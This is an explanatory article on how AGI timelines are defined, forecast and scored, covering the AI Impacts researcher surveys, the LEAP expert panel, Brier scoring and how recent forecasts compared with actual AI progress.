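# Methods for forecasting AGI timelines and their use in public debate

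## What an AGI forecast predicts and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Mark Gubrud used the term first, in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). A small field has since developed to forecast when AGI will arrive, and its practitioners call their forecasts timelines.

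A good AGI timeline is a probability distribution over many possible dates, but most people see only a single year in a headline. Two forecasters who name different years may disagree about how fast AI is improving. They may also be predicting different events, quoting different points on similar distributions, or making different assumptions about what governments will do.

### One name for several events

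In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides in the ensuing argument largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. By February 2026 *Nature* had run a piece arguing that current frontier models already qualify. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the matter is now debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the time they will spend inside it, but once they are in the thickening haze, they can't say at which step they entered.

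Forecasters need a question that can eventually be settled, so many of them replace "AGI" with something narrower. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, mostly drops the term and uses a sequence of more precise milestones instead.

The lowest milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this, in plain terms, as AI for which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company only has to prefer this if forced to choose, so an Automated Coder could exist without any layoffs. The Superhuman AI Researcher ranks above it. A company would rather have this system alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides writing code, the system needs "research taste", the skill of picking which experiments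 to run and learning the right things from them.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, but doesn't specify how much work counts as "most". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, such as reasoning and memory. They contrast this with a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used, which requires AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A system with a poor memory could meet that requirement without matching a well-educated adult's abilities. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has a four-part definition. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, considers it too strict because it includes robotics, where progress lags, and too loose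 because it omits the ability to carry out long projects.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project says such a system should be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses two milestones that are, as defined, harder still. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Read literally, "every" includes surgery and electrical wiring. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) exempts only aspects of work where being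 human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents put the two milestones decades apart, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, which would suggest similar dates.

The meaning of HLMI varies between surveys. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the newer survey's definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey's results.

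Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Superintelligence need not be the last milestone, because software could reach this level before anyone had built the machines to do the last manual jobs.

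Transformative AI is not on the ladder because it is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ord uses a looser definition, AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader of Ord's essay objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had crossed such a line. Ord conceded that the definition is vague but replied that a crisp milestone has its own problems. If the milestone is "AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs", the forecaster has to guess how hard the final 1% will be to replace, perhaps because the law requires a human to take responsibility. The forecaster must also work out how that date relates to the one that matters, such as the deadline for making AI safe. Both of them seem to have a point, and forecasters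 have not found a definition that avoids both kinds of problem.

### Existence, deployment and transformation

Even forecasts of the same event can refer to different dates. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products or workflows incorporate that ability. The onset of societal transformation is when AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics.

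The stages can be far apart in time. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. The lag for AI may well be shorter, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and because a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. But a company could keep its best system in-house for some time for legal or strategic reasons.

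A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because AGI could exist for years before it changes the economy. Which date matters depends on what the forecast is for. Anyone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to consider when AGI will first exist, since a dangerous capability can do damage before it is widely used. A ministry planning for schools or unemployment can rely more on forecasts of economic effects.

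Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, do so when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. The question Grace and colleagues put to researchers included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," but Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have misread it in the same way.

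### A worked forecast

The 10th percentile of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened, and other percentiles work the same way. The median is the 50th percentile. The mode is the most likely date, the peak of the curve, and the mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probability.

On a symmetrical bell curve the median, mode and mean coincide, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. Any one delay, such as a chip shortage, a missing idea or a financial crash, may be unlikely, but some delay is quite likely. The curve therefore tends to rise steeply, peak early and trail off slowly to the right. This long right tail puts the median later than the mode, and usually the mean later still.

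Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster judges that AGI is most likely to arrive 2.25 years later (the mode) and puts the median at 3.5 years. If the curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, those two numbers determine the whole curve. If *m* is the median and σ is the standard deviation of that bell curve, the mode is *m* × e^(−σ²) and the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2). Dividing the median by the mode gives e^(σ²) = 3.5 / 2.25 ≈ 1.56, so σ² is about 0.44 and σ is about 0.66. The mean is 3.5 × e^0.22, or about 4.4 years.

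The end of 2027 is 2.75 years after the forecast. The natural logarithm of 2.75 / 3.5 is −0.24, and dividing it by σ gives −0.36. About 36% of a standard bell curve lies below that point, so the forecast gives about a 36% chance of arrival before the end of 2027 (the similarity between −0.36 and 36% is a coincidence).

| Point on the curve | Years after April 2025 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
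|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.5 | autumn 2026 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.25 | July 2027 | 25% |
| Median | 3.5 | October 2028 | 50% |
| Mean | 4.4 | August 2029 | 63% |
| 90th percentile | 8.2 | mid-2033 | 90% |

Three newspapers could run the headlines "AGI expected in 2027", "AGI expected in 2028" and "AGI expected in 2029", and each would be reporting a real feature of the same forecast. A reader who takes the 2027 headline as a confident prediction is badly mistaken, because the forecaster puts the odds at nearly two to one against AGI arriving by the end of that year. If a newspaper prints the mode one year and the median the next, the forecaster will seem to have pushed the date back even if the forecast hasn't changed. Several outlets made this kind of comparison with the AI 2027 scenario, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI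 2027* (2026) objected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had called 2027 a modal prediction from the start.

A forecast also changes as time passes without AGI. Suppose AGI has not arrived by April 2027. The forecaster had put 20% on the two years before that date and must now spread the whole probability over the years that remain. This moves the median from October 2028 to about May 2029, even without other news.

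Real distributions can have much longer tails. Ord reproduces one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance by then. The median is 2030, and the 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this understates how informative the distribution is, but is still a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would hear as "three to five". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) also lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake.

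Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote AI 2027, gave a forecast with an even longer tail in December 2025. Its 10th percentile for the Automated Coder milestone was mid-2027, its median was mid-2032 and its 90th percentile was 2085. The mean of such a forecast is close to useless because it depends heavily on how the forecaster draws the far end of the tail. If the forecaster allows any chance that the milestone never arrives, there is no finite mean, but the median still exists as long as that chance is below half.

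### Forecasts with conditions

Many timelines are conditional, and people who repeat the date often drop the condition. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not attach this assumption to full automation of labor. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. The group adopted this rule only in the summer of 2026, and admitted that its documentation had previously implied an adjustment for such slowdowns while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

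Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one takes two more guesses. Suppose the 36% in the invented example holds only if nobody slows development. The forecaster also sees a 25% chance that governments or companies do slow it, and an 8% chance of AGI before the end of 2027 if they do. The overall chance is 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 8%, or 29%. An investor probably wants the 29%. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 36%, because that is the chance of AGI if nobody intervenes. If a slowdown does happen, the lack of AGI by the end of 2027 would not count against the conditional forecast, because its condition was not met.

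Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to also ask how a timeline would change under different policies. They point out that an official who is given only a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular decision would change it.

### What to ask of a date

It also matters how a forecast was made. Some researchers survey AI experts. Others put questions to panels of forecasters or to prediction platforms, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Models based on compute, the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system, estimate how much compute AGI would need and when developers will have it. Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend, such as growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, into the future. More elaborate models add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Scenario writers describe one possible course of events in detail,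 to test or communicate their expectations.

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. "Powerful AI" is not one of the standard milestones, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise version of the prediction that could be proved true or false. Anthropic's sentence, taken alone, gives only a date. To interpret any such forecast, a reader also needs to know what event it predicts, how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by that date, what conditions the forecast depends on, when it was made and by what method.

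## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey asking AI researchers when they expected AGI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used an older, less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence.

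Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four surveys with a harder milestone, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second survey reran the first with almost all the questions unchanged. The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from the third, which Grace and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025.

### Who answered

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 survey had gone to a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) replied.

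The 85% who did not respond may hold different views from those who did. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias. In a pilot, they offered some people $50 and others nothing. The paid group responded much more often, so they then offered the money to everyone. They also described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to respond than if the invitation had mentioned it.

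In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys suggests that a rate of about 10% is to be expected when a survey is sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair answer to the charge that the survey was sloppy, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal.

Comparing people who replied with people who didn't gives better evidence about response bias. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link to a person's answers about HLMI, but respondents with an undergraduate degree from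 Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Correcting for their underrepresentation would therefore bring the average date forward, by roughly half a year if their share of the sample is five percentage points too low.

Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey either. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. This check concerns risk, not dates, so it supports the timelines only indirectly. Nothing in these comparisons suggests an error of decades, though the wording of the questions can produce one.

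### Two ways to ask about a date

The software gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. The HLMI date is based on 1,714 people's answers, and the date for full automation of labor is based on 774.

Half of the respondents got questions that fixed the probability and asked for a date. In how many years would there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? The other half got questions that fixed the date and asked for a probability. How likely was HLMI within 10 years, 20 years and 40 years? (Most of the other milestones used 50 years in place of 40. The discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency.)

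The two groups gave different forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a person with a settled view should give equivalent answers to both versions of the question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw replies. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, respondents gave a median answer of 20 years. When asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, they gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first version and 34 years away for the second.

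Researchers give different answers when asked for three dates than when asked for three probabilities. This is a framing effect, in which a change to the question that ought not to matter changes the answers. Sarma and colleagues put the size of such effects at 10 to 15 years, which is slightly too low for this case. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that asking for three dates presupposes that the event will happen, whereas a sceptic asked for three probabilities can enter zero each time. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The published date therefore combines two quite different sets of answers, and they count the framing effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

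The evidence for a change between surveys is stronger. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combines both versions.

### From individual answers to one year

Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a full timeline by fitting a gamma distribution, one of a family of lopsided curves often used to model waiting times. Two numbers, shape and scale, determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's answers but usually not all three. They used the curve that minimised the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

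Some of the fits are bad. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

The next step, averaging the curves, matters far more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the milestone would have arrived by then. The 50% date is where this averaged curve crosses 50%, which is not the average of respondents' own 50% dates.

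Two invented respondents show the difference. The first expects HLMI soon. The second gives the same probabilities at ten times the distance.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 5 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| Late respondent | 50 years | 100 years | 180 years |
| Average of the two dates | 27.5 years | 55 years | 99 years |
| Date on the averaged curve | about 6 years | about 26 years | about 150 years |

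After 26 years, the early respondent is about 99% sure that HLMI has arrived, and the late respondent gives it about 1%. The mean is 50%, so a newspaper would report that "experts" expect HLMI in 26 years, although one expects it much sooner and the other much later. The averaged curve is much wider than a curve made by averaging the two respondents' dates. It reaches 10% almost as soon as the early respondent's curve does, but doesn't reach 90% until the late respondent is also fairly confident.

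Averaging the dates would be worse in practice than averaging the probability curves, because some people answer "never". The 2023 analysis recorded this as 100 million years. A few such answers pushed the mean for a 50% chance of full automation of labor to 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. When the curves are averaged, a "never" only slightly lowers the combined probability.

The averaged curve has its own weakness when opinion splits into camps. In the invented example, it rises only from about 45% to about 55% between year 18 and year 50, so even a small shift in the curve, such as from a few people changing their minds, can move the 50% date by a decade or more.

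### The headline dates

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The expansion from two publication venues to six doesn't explain the change, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

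The forecasts in the table have not moved steadily earlier. The HLMI forecast changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast for full automation of labor moved later by 28 years before moving earlier. The survey also covers narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. From 2022 to 2023, forecasts for these tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later.

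The full HLMI curve from 2023 gives a 10% chance by 2027, about 20% by 2031 and 80% only by about 2110. This wide range does not show how much respondents disagree. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave estimates from 1% to 60% for the chance that machines could do all human work by 2048.

### Why tasks and occupations lie 69 years apart

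Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation of labor should follow HLMI almost immediately. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain much of the gap, people would have to expect a catastrophe that holds science back for decades, and nothing else in the survey suggests that many do. The difference in preceding questions seems more promising as an explanation. Before answering about full automation of labor, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may well have led them to choose later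 dates.

Besides the confusion of feasibility with adoption, the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". 80,000 Hours wonders whether some respondents pictured a few people keeping jobs that others want a human to do, such as being a priest. The question included an instruction to ignore the advantage of being human in such jobs.

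The replies about AI researchers help to distinguish between these explanations. Asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task, but only a 10% chance that they could do the job of an AI researcher. The median for all occupations was 2%. The first two answers can't both be right, because a machine that beats people at every task also beats AI researchers at theirs. Physical work can't explain the difference, since AI research involves little of it. Respondents seem to have reacted more to the word "occupation", or to the effort of imagining a particular job, than to the amount of work the question covered.

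The gap shows that researchers as a group give very different dates for nearly the same event, but not that any one of them holds contradictory views, because the survey assigned its questions at random. The gap is even stranger given that the median respondent put an 80% chance on global technological progress being dramatically faster 30 years after HLMI. If so, engineers would have much better tools for automating the last few jobs, yet would still need another four decades. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect such machines to exist for generations while the world carries on as normal, and suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

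Another survey question gives a modest reason to prefer the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. Extending those rates without any acceleration gives a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation of labor. But reaching human level in one research area is easier than beating people at everything, so the comparison overstates the support for the earlier date.

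Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation of labor, and proposes merging the two questions. The merged forecast, using the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Merging prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it also produces a compromise between two answers, at least one of which must be badly wrong. Adamczewski also has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. A newspaper with only one sentence for the survey would report it more fairly by giving both dates.

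### The 2024 survey and the forecast about mathematics

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *ESPAI 2024*. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part. AI Impacts says the methods were very similar to those of 2023, and almost all the questions were the same.

The forecasts for one of those questions can now be checked. The question describes an AI that receives a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. (These are seven problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize.) Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system within a year if it chose to. In 2023 the combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. In the 2024 survey the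 median was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

In September 2026, 21 months after that survey, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. Todd says that formally validating the result could take several years, but that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

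A 50% date of 2054 allows for an earlier arrival, and one surprise can't show that the whole set of probabilities was wrong. But other forecasts were also too late. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to routinely produce theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later, when AI could arguably do this already, they moved the date to 2025.

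The researchers also had some warning. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Five months later, the forecast date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was still no earlier than it had been in 2023. Todd, who had given the milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027, says he wrongly assumed that original insight would be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. Many survey respondents may have assumed the same. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

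The miss is limited evidence about when HLMI will arrive, because HLMI requires machines to do even the last and hardest task, and mathematics has turned out not to be that task. The 2023 respondents forecast that it would take 17 years for AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and a proof about fluids doesn't directly bring that closer. But the miss does reduce confidence in the respondents' sense of which tasks are hard for AI, and an HLMI forecast also depends on that sense.

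### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

80,000 Hours argues that a researcher can publish at a top conference as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Grace and colleagues largely agree, writing that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who answered the questions about dates, because these people had given a milestone a lower chance of arriving by a later year than by an earlier one.

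Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel out. It doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, as the respondents seem to have done about mathematics, and a larger sample would only have measured that mistake more precisely.

AI Impacts' better defence is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to regulate AI now or later is already guessing how fast it will develop, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Grace asks readers to treat the dates as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study, not as numbers to act on. Used that way, the 2023 survey supports the fairly strong claim that many people who build AI systems thought it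 realistic that machines would outperform them at everything within a few decades, but it gives little reason to prefer 2047 to 2035 or 2070.

The design also makes it hard to tell whose guesses deserve more weight. AI Impacts keeps the replies anonymous and invites a new set of authors each time, so respondents don't build the public track record they could on a panel that answers repeatedly and is scored.

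## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the scoring of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Roughly once a month, the Institute asks the same people five or six questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the first three surveys that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

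### Who sits on the panel

The AI Impacts surveys went only to researchers who publish at AI venues. LEAP aims to include the broader group of people a policymaker would be likely to consult. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

Another 60 panelists are superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed unusually accurate over several years, which luck alone would not explain. About 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions, so the Institute can compare all three groups.

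Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and spend a median of 44 minutes on each. Superforecasters earn $1,000 for the year and spend twice as long on each.

The experts who agreed to take part differ from those who didn't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, made up 14% of the experts the Institute invited but 28% of those who replied. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, but the differences in effective altruism ties and lab employment seemed the most likely to matter.

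### Why the panel asks about the near future

When one expert forecasts AGI in 2030 and another in 2070, a government has to decide whom to trust long before it can check both forecasts. LEAP therefore combines long-range questions with questions about events due within months or a few years, such as benchmark scores, investment and electricity use. If the people who are more accurate on the near-term questions also tend to expect AGI earlier or later than others do, that is some reason to give their timelines more weight. Murphy and colleagues intend to test for such a link but have not yet reported one.

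This only works if everyone agrees afterwards on what happened, so panelists see detailed rules for settling each question before they answer. Forecasters who set their own questions often find them hard to settle. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review of earlier predictions, easily confirmed that AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, because several systems got a perfect score. It also reviewed a prediction that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had found more than a dozen new results by then, but readers doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper by itself, so the forecaster called the prediction ambiguous.

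### How a scoring rule works

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A panelist who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

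Squaring the error gives panelists a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a panelist believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". LEAP uses proper rules to award prizes for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid its respondents the same amount whatever they answered.

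Many LEAP questions call for a numerical answer, such as a benchmark score, and panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The standard scoring rule for percentiles penalizes a forecast in proportion to its distance from the outcome. For the 75th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large if the outcome lands above the forecast as if it lands below, so a panelist does best by giving a number they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The percentiles also show how unsure each panelist is. Across these questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from the experts' own uncertainty.

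### Forecasts against outcomes

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has since compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Most panelists forecast a lower score, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. The median expert had expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%.

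| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's review | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 15 Metaculus users | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
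| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most panelists | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment, by late 2026 | Most forecasters | No large effect | No large effect |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

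On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says that most people expected 3 hours and that AI reached that in April, presumably dating it by the model rather than the measurement. The figure exceeded only the public's median forecast, but about four-fifths of the rise that the experts and superforecasters expected over eight months had occurred within three weeks. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours still looked on track in October.

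The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work may have missed mostly because its starting point was wrong. Murphy and colleagues showed panelists an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant a doubling. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the revised estimate is right, AI-assisted work had already reached the panel's 2025 forecast in 2024. Measured from the new baseline, it grew by about 40%, less than the doubling the panel expected.

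Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. The 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) were 25 points too high. The sample is tiny, but it shows that forecasters could overestimate AI performance on FrontierMath, which LEAP panelists soon greatly underestimated.

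Todd says he missed partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He says he also thought in percentage points, even though doubling from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling from 10% to 20%.

His revenue forecast, by contrast, may turn out to be too high. He expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Their revenue passed the superforecasters' lower figure five months before that date.

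Forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment were right, but this was a fairly easy forecast because both usually change slowly. Their accuracy doesn't show that they understand how AI will affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about the economic future mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will come. The panel can't score beliefs about those effects until such AI exists.

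### Which group has done best

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader said "six months", people should have expected six to 18 months.

The Institute's early results partly support this. In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts on most questions, and superforecasters expected slightly less than the experts. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. AI progress then exceeded most of the forecasts, so the groups that had expected more progress were more accurate.

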